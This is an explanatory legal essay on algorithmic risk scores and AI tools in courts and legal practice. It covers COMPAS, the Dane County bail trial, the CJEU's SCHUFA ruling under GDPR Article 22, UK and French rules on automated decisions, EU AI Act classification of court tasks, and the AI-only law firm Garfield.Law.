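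Language models make the question more pressing. A PSA printout gives a judge numbers and a one-line recommendation, while a language model can produce several paragraphs of reasons that sound like a colleague's. This could make its advice easier to check, because a judge can compare the reasons with the file, or easier to accept, because the work seems to have been done already. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated a language model on the Dane County cases and found that it would have made worse bail decisions than the judge. This suggests that following its advice would have been a mistake, but they tested the model as a replacement and no judge saw its output, so we don't know whether judges would have followed it. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing judges the model's advice in some cases and hiding it in others at random, as the clerks did with the PSA.

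### Is assisting a judge safer than replacing one?

Most rules on AI in courts treat assisting a judge as safe and replacing her as dangerous, but some legal scholars doubt that this is true in general. They argue that a judge is kept involved to catch the software's errors, which she can do only if she can tell when its output is wrong. In *Loomis*, neither the sentencing judge nor the justices knew how COMPAS weighed its factors, and a written caution that the method is secret does not help a judge spot a bad score.

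Errors are also hard to trace when a judge and a program both contribute to one decision. The program finds patterns in past records, the judge weighs reasons, and afterwards nobody can tell which of them produced the result. Researchers can at least test fully automated decisions as a whole, as the Dane County researchers did when they compared the PSA with the judges.

Critics also worry that people question software less when they think of it as only an aid. Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS at sentencing before anyone had completed a study of how well it worked in the state. It is hard to imagine a legislature letting a program pass sentences without such a study. Having software advise and a judge decide may appeal to people mainly because it sits between two extremes and leaves a person to blame, but neither feature makes errors less common. These critics would prefer to give software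 well-defined tasks that need no judicial expertise and to choose deliberately between judge and machine for the rest.

Defenders of AI assistance can fairly say that the human made a difference in Dane County. Following the PSA alone would have meant cash bail for many people who did not need to pay it, and judges prevented this by overriding the tool. But the trial also found that judges did no better with the PSA than without it, so the results offer little support for adding the tool.

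The comparison can also favour the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, built a more powerful algorithm and simulated its use in bail decisions. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with the judges' decisions. If those estimates are right, a judge who often overrode such an algorithm would lose much of the benefit. Whether assistance leads to fewer errors than replacement therefore depends on how good the particular program and judges are, and the critics are right that there is no general rule.

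It is also hard to divide the work so that a program estimates the risk and the judge decides how much risk is acceptable. The judge's part is a question of values that no data can settle. But the better judges in the study by Angelova and her co-authors seem to have done well because they noticed things about the risk itself that the algorithm had missed, and a strict division would stop them from using what they knew.

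The stronger reply is that a judge, unlike a program, can be made to answer for a decision. Loomis could challenge his judge's reasoning in a higher court, and the judge had to explain himself at a hearing. Critics can reply that Loomis got only an assurance he could not test. That is true in his case, but partly because the Wisconsin Supreme Court required so little of the sentencing judge. Abrahamson's rule would have required the judge to say at the time, in front of Loomis, what he thought the score was worth and why it should count against Loomis in particular.

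## SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score can itself be a decision, even if someone else has the final say. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German company that produced the score. The CJEU looked at what usually happened to people with bad scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, facing a similar question seven years earlier, had to rely largely on a judge's own account of how much a risk score had influenced him.

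### A refused loan and a missing explanation

SCHUFA sells businesses estimates of how likely a consumer is to do something, such as repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

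According to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The CJEU answered in December 2023 and left the Wiesbaden court to decide the case.

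### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU divided this into three conditions, all of which must be met.

First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing. The CJEU considered this condition met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases."

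Which act counts as the decision matters most for the second condition. If the decision is the bank's refusal, an employee who considers the application may take the refusal outside Article 22, because it is no longer solely automated. If the decision is the score, the employee gets involved too late to change how it was produced, and the bank's actions matter only as evidence of how much the score affects people.

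The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains. An organisation may still make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In all three cases, the person must at least be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

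The ruling therefore did not ban credit scores. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised what SCHUFA did. That court had serious doubts, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### Why the CJEU did not stop at the bank

The CJEU's main practical argument was about explanations. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had calculated the score, and the bank, which might have that duty, generally would not know. The CJEU also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by dividing the work in this way.

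This argument is persuasive because OQ had already asked SCHUFA, which knew how her score was calculated, and SCHUFA had told her that someone else made the decisions.

The ruling gives "decision" a wider meaning than "determination". SCHUFA has no power to refuse anyone a loan, and a bank is free to lend to a person with a very poor score. But SCHUFA now has legal duties because of how much weight its recommendation carries in practice, regardless of who formally refuses the loan. *Raddatz* did not require anyone to count how often district judges rejected a magistrate's report, but that count would matter under the CJEU's approach.

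Genicot welcomes the ruling but finds it hard to apply. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that uses it as the only criterion, but not at one that treats it as one factor among several. Yet the GDPR requires the credit agency to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a bank, employer or insurer will use the score.

Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores. This approach would be much easier to administer, but a score's actual weight would no longer determine whether it counts as a decision.

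### How strong is "strongly," and who must prove it?

The CJEU's answer applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score, and elsewhere in the judgment the court refers to the score's "determining role." The court gave no percentage and did not need one, because refusal in almost all cases was clearly enough. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a bank that refuses 75% of applicants with poor scores.

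The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned only poor scores. A bank might still turn down many applicants with good scores for other reasons. The relevant figure therefore seems to be how often an unfavourable output leads to an unfavourable result, rather than how often the human and the software agree overall.

The judgment is also unclear about who has to prove the score's influence. The CJEU repeated that a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. OQ could argue from this that SCHUFA has to show that banks do not draw strongly on its scores. SCHUFA could reply that OQ must first show that Article 22 applies. The CJEU did not have to settle this because the Wiesbaden court had already made a factual finding on the scores' influence.

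OQ has the better argument in practical terms. An applicant has one refusal letter, while the bank has records of thousands of applications, and the agency can refuse to sell its scores unless the bank gives it access to those records. A data protection authority can also investigate on its own initiative, which helps when the evidence is a pattern that no individual can see.

### Two court tools, followed in 70% and 98% of cases

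Suppose two courts each buy a program that reads applications to waive court fees and recommends granting or refusing them. A refusal can keep a poor litigant out of court, so its effect is significant. Judges follow the first program in 70% of cases and the second in 98%. At first sight, only the second program resembles SCHUFA's score.

But the judges could follow the first program 70% of the time overall and still follow its recommendations to refuse far more often. Out of 1,000 applications, the program might recommend refusing 300 and granting 700. The judges refuse 290 of the 300 but, being stricter than the program, grant only 410 of the 700. They have followed it in 700 cases, or 70%, but they have followed 97% of its recommendations to refuse. An applicant whom the program marked for refusal would have a good argument that Article 22 applies.

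The 98% agreement rate could also be misleading. Perhaps the second program compares the applicant's income with a limit in the statute, and judges who could not see its output would reach the same result in 97% of cases. The program would then have very little influence. This is realistic, since Dane County's judges matched 70% of recommendations they had not seen.

The words "draws strongly" suggest that the test is how much the score influences the decision, but the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what happened after a poor score. The difference between influence and outcome probably matters little for banks, since many of them, according to Genicot, automatically refuse anyone below a certain score. It matters a great deal for judges who read the file. A court that wanted to show that its judges reach their own conclusions could run a trial like Dane County's. A litigant cannot run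 such a trial, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the court.

SCHUFA is also difficult to apply to a court that builds and runs its own program, because the CJEU emphasised that the case involved three parties: the applicant, the agency and the bank. Such a court has both the duty to explain and the information it needs, so there is less reason to treat the recommendation as a separate decision. A litigant would instead have to argue that the judge's own ruling was solely automated. European data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that a token human gesture does not stop a decision from being solely automated, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it.

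### What the explanation must contain

SCHUFA established that a credit agency may owe people an explanation but left open how detailed it must be. The CJEU took up that question in an Austrian dispute over a mobile phone contract. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though the customer's credit score was good.

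In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the explanation of an automated decision must allow the person affected to understand and challenge it. *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (MLex, 2025) reports that the company has to describe the "procedure and principles" it applied so that she can tell which of her personal data it used. The company does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

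That suggestion is useful because it gives the person something to check. If she learns that one unpaid bill made the difference, she can look for the receipt. She would not learn whether the company was right to give an unpaid bill so much weight, but she would know what to dispute.

A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. Loomis had no such procedure for finding out how COMPAS had scored him.

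### The proposal to amend Article 22

In 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus," a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The Commission wanted the article to state that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, instead of stating that people have a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

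The exceptions would remain, but the change of wording could still matter because courts often interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more generously. The clarification about contracts could matter more. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), warned in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company had designed its service to depend on it.

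Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, seem to have accepted part of this criticism. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later Council draft, *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026), describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but appears to keep the clarification about contracts.

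The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Once it does, the two institutions and the Commission have to negotiate the final text. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it. The dispute over contracts should matter little to courts, because a litigant has no contract with the judge.

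### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

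The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards," according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. This leaves it more to the person affected to act, and she may not know that she has anything to challenge.

The Act also defines when a decision is solely automated, which the GDPR never did. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

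The ICO published draft guidance on these rules, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March 2026. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the ICO expected to finish the guidance that summer. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, a commentary on the ICO's approach to recruitment, describes the required human involvement as active and genuine. A human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

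Any judge who signs an order has that authority, so the requirement of active and genuine involvement has to separate a careful judge from one who signs sixty refusals in ten minutes. This requirement comes closer than SCHUFA to testing whether someone considered the merits. A judge who agrees with the program in 98% of fee applications should pass the UK test if she reads every one. She should fail if she never opens the files, even if the program is usually right.

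But outsiders can measure agreement rates, whereas a judge's attention is difficult to observe, and a court is unlikely to let a litigant question her about it. It would probably be best to combine the two tests and require a court with a high agreement rate to show what its judges do with the files.

Experience outside the courts gives some reason for concern. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO also examined more than 30 employers' use of automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. Employers have different incentives from judges, but both may have a long queue of files that a program has already sorted.

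### How far the rules reach courts

The GDPR applies to courts in civil cases, and a judgment has legal effects, so Article 22 would cover a judgment that software issued alone. A member state could authorise such judgments by law if it provided safeguards. Enforcement is weaker than it is against a bank because the GDPR, to protect judicial independence, bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. A litigant would normally have to raise the issue with the courts themselves. The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems used in courts if it classifies them as high-risk.

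Criminal cases mostly fall under a different law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which covers the use of personal data to investigate and prosecute crimes and carry out sentences. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent, which makes sense because a suspect can rarely refuse freely.

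The key words in the two articles are similar enough that a defendant could argue that SCHUFA's reasoning should apply to a risk score at sentencing. He would still have to show that judges draw strongly on the score. Dane County's judges set cash bail in only about half of the cases where the program recommended it, and that rate would probably not be enough. An explanation would also be harder to get, because the directive's right of access does not include the logic of an automated decision. The Council's May draft leaves any matching changes to the directive until after the new GDPR rules pass.

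France has had a stricter rule since its first data protection act in 1978. Under what is now Article 47 of that act, when a court decision involves assessing a person's behaviour, the court may not base it on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. For other decisions with legal or significant effects, the same article prohibits automated processing only as the *sole* basis, with some exceptions. The rule for courts omits the word "sole", so a French judge could not make a sentence based on a personality score lawful by signing it, or even by adding her own careful reasoning.

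The French rule would probably have kept COMPAS out of Loomis's sentencing, but it does not cover programs that calculate interest, summarise a contract dispute or draft a ruling on an unpaid invoice, because they do not evaluate anyone's personality. Even at sentencing, a judge could say that she had looked at a score but based the sentence on other facts. A French appeal court would then have to decide what it means for a sentence to be "based" on a score, much as Chief Justice Roggensack tried to distinguish relying on COMPAS from considering it.

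## The EU AI Act: sorting court tasks by their effect on the outcome

Whether the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in Article 22 apply depends on how a decision was made. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead classifies software in advance, by the task its provider (usually the developer) intends it for. A program intended to draft judgments is a high-risk AI system whether the judges who use it check every sentence or none. Courts may still use it, but the Act imposes duties on testing, documentation and human oversight.

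This approach does not require anyone to work out what went on in a judge's mind, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not do in *Loomis*. But the classification is useful only if it identifies the tasks that can change the outcome of a case.

### The rule and its exceptions

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including law enforcement, employment and the administration of justice. Point 8(a) covers software intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to "a concrete set of facts." It also covers similar software in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures if the result has legal effects for the parties.

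The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats research and application as alternatives, so a program that helps with either is covered, although the word "and" could suggest that it has to help with both. The Commission's reading makes the category much wider, which gives companies that sell research tools to courts a reason to dispute it.

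Recital 61, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not normally create duties. Whether software may issue a ruling without a judge therefore depends mostly on other rules, such as Article 22 of the GDPR and national procedural law. The Act forbids none of the court tasks discussed below, whereas Quebec has a list of forbidden tasks.

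Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk category if the system is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of human work that is already complete, such as polishing a text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
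- perform a preparatory task for a later assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

All four rest on the idea that such a system does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. According to the European Commission, a program that supplies general information, such as references to the relevant statutes, can count as preparatory. A program that recommends a result in a specific case does not qualify, because the Commission presumes that a recommendation plays a decisive role. A provider could not avoid the high-risk category by showing that its recommendations had as little influence as those in Dane County.

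Systems that profile people never qualify for an exception, which would rule out a tool like COMPAS. For other systems, the provider decides whether an exception applies. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the provider must document this assessment before selling the system and must register it. Authorities can then check the record, but the initial assessment is made by a company that would save money by deciding that an exception applies.

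### The Commission's examples

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They were due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It had not done so by 20 November, when The Legal 500 published its article, so the examples may still change. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's interpretation.

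The table's examples come from the draft and also appear in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act website. The table starts with the tasks furthest from the decision and ends with those closest to it.

| Task | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Outside point 8(a) | Records speech without analysing it |
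| Assigning cases by judges' specialism, workload and holidays | Outside point 8(a) | Administrative work |
| Searching case law by keyword or area of law | Outside point 8(a) | Finds sources without interpreting them |
| Sorting new claims by type | Covered but exempt | Narrow procedural and preparatory task |
| Checking a judge's finished draft for missed facts | Covered but exempt | Improves completed human work |
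| Selecting precedents to fit the facts | High-risk | Helps interpret the law and apply it to the case |
| Recommending whether a case is admissible | High-risk | Involves a substantive assessment |
| Drafting a judgment | High-risk | Helps with both the facts and the law |

Small changes can move a program from one category to another. A transcription program may correct legal terms, tell speakers apart and help a judge find the moment when a witness mentioned a contract. If it also summarises the key arguments or assesses their relevance, the Commission says its category could change, because the program is then selecting what matters.

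A program that assigns cases could likewise fall under point 8(a) if it also assessed whether the court had jurisdiction, or whether one judge or a panel should hear the case. Those are legal questions about the particular case, unlike the question of when a judge is on holiday.

Searching for precedents becomes high-risk when the program uses the facts of the case to choose them. A search for "family maintenance" gives every judge the same list, whatever case she is deciding. A program that picks precedents to match the case file has to treat some facts as more important than others, which is already part of legal reasoning.

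This boundary is less firm than it looks in the table. The Commission also discusses a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results. It treats this database as covered by point 8(a) but exempt, although it says elsewhere that advanced search tools generally fall outside point 8(a). The difference matters to providers because an exempt system needs a documented assessment and registration, while a system outside point 8(a) needs neither. A judge who types the facts of her case into the database may also get much the same help as from a high-risk precedent finder. The two systems would then differ mainly in the purpose their providers state for them.

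Software can label the printer's new claim against the café as a contract dispute, and carry out technical checks, without being high-risk. It becomes high-risk if it assesses the claim, for example by recommending whether the court should admit it, even if court staff review the recommendation later.

The main difference between checking a draft and writing one is whether the judge or the program goes first. The exempt program starts only after the judge has finished her draft, and compares it with the file. It could show the judge in the café case that she has not mentioned the phone call, but not whether the owner or the printer was more believable. This is probably the most attractive arrangement in the table, because the judge has considered the merits before she sees any output.

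The reminder about the phone call fits the exception a little awkwardly, though. The Commission says an improvement should not change anyone's legal position, but the reminder is most valuable when it leads the judge to take $800 off the bill. The best answer is probably that the judge, not the program, makes that change.

### Why harmless parts can add up to a high-risk system

Some courts receive thousands of nearly identical claims, for example from airline passengers or car buyers. The Commission describes a three-module system for such cases. The first module extracts the facts from each claim and groups similar claims. The second searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning. The third suggests passages for the new ruling, based on how those earlier cases ended.

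The first module on its own could be exempt as a preparatory task. Combined with the others, it is part of a high-risk system because the way it groups claims affects which precedents the judge sees and which text the system proposes. If it groups the café with customers who simply did not pay, that error can lead to the wrong ruling even if the other modules work perfectly.

The Commission assesses the combination as a single system so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. It applies the same approach to AI agents that carry out linked actions. The CJEU had a similar concern about avoiding the rules in SCHUFA.

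A module can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not feed into the assessment of individual cases. This test should be fairly easy to apply to a product that one company sells as a package. It is harder to apply if a court buys a sorting program from one supplier and a drafting program from another and connects them itself, since each supplier may have assessed only its own product. The Legal 500 notes that the amended Act specifies what information and technical help an original provider owes to whoever becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but this helps only if someone notices that connecting the programs has created such a system.

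### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

The European Commission reasons that classification depends on a program's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. A provider therefore cannot make a drafting program low-risk by requiring a judge to approve each draft. Human involvement can only help show that one of the exceptions applies, for instance because a judge has already completed the work that the software will check.

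Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's new rules on solely automated decisions probably don't cover a ruling if the judge read the machine's draft carefully and rewrote half of it, but the program that wrote the draft is still high-risk under the AI Act.

If a system is classified as high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

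This order makes sense because if a reviewer's approval were enough to lower the classification, providers would add an approval button, and the programs that most need testing would be exempt from it. The order also gives providers duties before anyone has lost a case, so the judge who signs the decision is no longer solely accountable.

But Article 14 cannot do much about a judge who can override a program but doesn't have time to. A good interface might make checking faster by showing which document each sentence of a draft relies on, but she could still approve drafts without reading them.

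### Can a chronology steer a case as much as a draft?

The Commission places one more tool outside point 8(a). The tool searches the evidence in a large case and builds a chronology of "certain events" that the evidence documents. According to the Commission, it organises the material without analysing it or drawing conclusions.

Suppose the file in the café case contains an order form, a delivery note, an invoice and two reminders. The program lists them in order with the correct dates, but it omits the phone call, which left no document and appears only in the owner's defence. A judge who starts with the chronology reads accurate entries about a customer who accepted a delivery and then ignored two reminders, but sees no sign of the $800 dispute.

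A draft judgment might do less harm than the chronology. If the draft said that no evidence supported the owner's account of the call, the judge would at least learn that the call was disputed, and the owner could challenge that sentence on appeal. But she might never find out that a chronology existed, because nothing requires the judge to mention it in the ruling.

The Commission could reasonably reply that a chronology does not say who should win, and that the judge still has to find the facts, apply the law and write reasons. If every tool that affected what a judge read first were high-risk, the category would include the court's filing system. A chronology with references to the evidence may also help a judge find something she would otherwise miss in ten thousand pages.

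Still, the Commission's own reasoning on sorting tools supports the opposite conclusion. The Commission says that a program makes a value judgement when it labels material as "useful" or "less useful" for a human assessment, and that this goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A program that organises visa files can likewise lose its exemption if it filters out or hides documents. Choosing which events belong in a chronology of a long case requires much the same judgement. It would be more consistent to exclude from the category a program that lists every dated document and to include one that picks out the important events.

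Under the draft, software that summarises a finished judgment for the press is outside point 8(a), and the database that summarises published decisions is exempt. A summary of the key arguments at a hearing, however, could be high-risk. These answers are consistent if the test is whether the judge receives a summary of a case before she decides it. On that view, the program that summarised the café's position for the judge only as "disputes the quality of the goods" should be high-risk, even though it suggested no result.

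Tasks that involve no summary can also affect the outcome. Some bail judges override an algorithm better than others, so a defendant's prospects may depend on which judge gets the case. A program that assigns cases by workload is not designed to favour either side, but a fault could send certain kinds of case to certain judges for months. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights, but leaves transcription outside point 8(a) because the software is not intended to analyse anything.

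A program can also be mistaken for high-risk. One that only checks a fee-relief applicant's income against a statutory limit applies the law to a set of facts, so it looks high-risk even if it hardly ever changes a judge's decision.

The Act thus classifies court tasks by how close they are to the decision. Closeness is often a fair guide to influence, and a provider can assess it before any court has used the product, whereas influence in the SCHUFA sense can be observed only once the product is in use. Closeness is a weaker guide early in the process, where a program can influence the decision by choosing what the judge will see.

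### The French report on court uses of AI

*Préparer la Cour de cassation de demain* ("Preparing the Court of Tomorrow") examines many of the same tasks (Cour de cassation, 2025). For this report, an internal working group at the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, asked all of the court's judges and registry staff what they needed and interviewed about twenty outside experts and officials.

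People sometimes cite this report as rejecting all software that helps judges decide, as Meneceur (2025) does in *La transformation numérique de la justice*. He attributes the rejection to the need to preserve the judge's full role, avoid dependence on software and keep case law from freezing. He also thinks that the limits of language models influenced the group. A model trained on published rulings has data on the results of cases but not on the hearings and arguments that led to them. It may also give too much weight to the many routine rulings of lower courts and too little to the few leading judgments that should guide them.

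The report's own summary is more cautious, saying that the group identified no *need* for decision support at the Cour de cassation, partly because its judges are highly specialised in their subjects and in the technique of reviewing appeals. It adds that such tools would raise major ethical and legal questions for a court of last resort, probably more acute than in lower courts. The warning is strong, but the finding concerns one unusual court. A judge who handles small debts, family disputes and evictions in the same week might well say that she needs such tools.

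The group was more open to other uses. Since 2020, the Cour de cassation has used a program to send written appeals to the right civil chamber, with a success rate above 90%. Staff previously had to know nearly 200 subject codes to do this. The group also saw great value in drafting tools for large sets of similar cases, but warned that the more a drafting tool can affect the decision, the more ethical questions it raises. The Commission's table follows much the same idea.

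The working group expected most court uses to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category because the exceptions were numerous and fairly wide. In its draft, published a year later, the Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. The program that routes appeals would probably still be exempt, but software that drafts text for similar cases or finds precedents by analysing the parties' arguments probably would not.

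The Cour de cassation also proposed a principle that deals with the chronology better than the Commission's categories do. People should remain involved at every stage, from analysing the file to writing the decision, and AI should help only with specific points, and only at the judge's request and under her control. A judge who has read the café's defence before asking for a chronology will notice that the phone call is missing, but a judge who finds the chronology at the top of the file may not. Classifying software cannot distinguish these two cases, because both judges use the same program.

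### When the duties start, and whose software escapes them

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed GDPR changes, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for court software and the other uses in Annex III. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management.

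Courts may have considerably longer to comply. The Act covers systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but The Legal 500 notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If courts count as public authorities here, a court that adopts a drafting program in 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.

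Point 8(a) does not cover lawyers' software because, as the European Commission explains, parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The Commission treats experts similarly, so the rule may cover an expert appointed by the court but not one hired by a party. A program could therefore read the café file, select precedents and draft an argument for the printer's lawyer without being high-risk, but become high-risk if its provider also offered it to the judge for use in her ruling.

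This is reasonable because a lawyer's draft binds nobody and the other side can answer it. The case for it is weaker if the café's owner has no lawyer and cannot tell that a precedent is irrelevant or invented. It is weaker still if the judge copies the printer's argument into her ruling, because a machine's reasoning would then become part of a binding judgment without passing through any system the Act treats as high-risk.

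## Lawyers: what a legal professional may leave to software

A lawyer's letter or draft does not bind anyone, and the EU's AI Act leaves lawyers' own tools outside its high-risk category. But clients rely on their lawyers' judgement, and lawyers answer for it to clients, the court and their regulator. The question is therefore how much work lawyers can hand to software and still be responsible for it in practice, not only in name. In England, a regulator has approved a firm that hands most of its work to software, and the courts have reconsidered how much a solicitor may leave to a human assistant.

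### How Garfield.Law handles a debt claim

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services purely through AI. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded the firm to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Young's brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber, had usually written off such debts because pursuing them cost too much.

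Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how the firm, Garfield, pursues unpaid invoices. The client uploads the invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the time limit for suing has passed, advises whether the client has a claim, and checks the company register to see whether the debtor is solvent. It then offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The client reviews the facts in the letter, and the letter states clearly that Garfield is an AI service.

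If the debtor replies, the software asks the client about the debtor's reasons and drafts a response. It can then issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor does not answer, or respond to a defence. For a trial, it prepares the bundle of documents and a skeleton argument, a written outline of the case.

The software takes no step without the client's approval. It also cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models because they can invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

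### What the client can check and what she cannot

Young says that the client supplies the facts, while the system supplies the knowledge of procedure and the recommendations. A client can therefore tell whether a letter states the right sum, but probably not whether the claim is legally sound, though a solicitor could. When the firm launched, Young was monitoring every document the software generated, and he planned to check only a sample once he was confident in the results. Under that plan, some letters would go out with the client's approval of the facts but without a lawyer having checked the law.

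The client also has an interest in the outcome. Suppose the printer in the café dispute used a service like this. The invoice is for $2,400, so the program drafts a letter demanding that amount, and the printer approves it. The program would have no information about the disputed phone call unless the printer supplied it. Approval protects the printer from making a claim it does not want to make, but does little to protect the café.

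The café's main protection is the solicitor's duties to the court, which include not misleading it and making only arguable claims. If the café's owner never replies and the printer applies for judgment by default, the solicitor may be the last person with a duty to notice a problem. Young argues that defendants benefit too, because they receive properly presented claims in courts where many people have no lawyer. He is probably right about simple unpaid invoices, but a well-presented claim can still omit a relevant fact, such as a phone call.

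### The firm's record so far

Garfield won its first trial in 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelancer, sued a hospitality business for unpaid fees, and the business hired solicitors and counterclaimed. According to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, the software did all the legal work before the trial, and Garfield then hired a junior barrister to present the case. After a three-hour hearing on 14 May, the court awarded Taquidir £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. She had paid Garfield about £400 in fees.

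Mint's *Can AI replace lawyers?* reports that the software drafted four witness statements and that the trial involved seven witnesses. Dominic Li, the barrister, accepted that AI could prepare a case much more cheaply, but said winning a contested trial still took "a human on their feet in court."

The firm reports that its clients have started more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, so people seem to want the service. To judge the supervision, one would also need to know how many claims failed and how often a solicitor had to correct a document.

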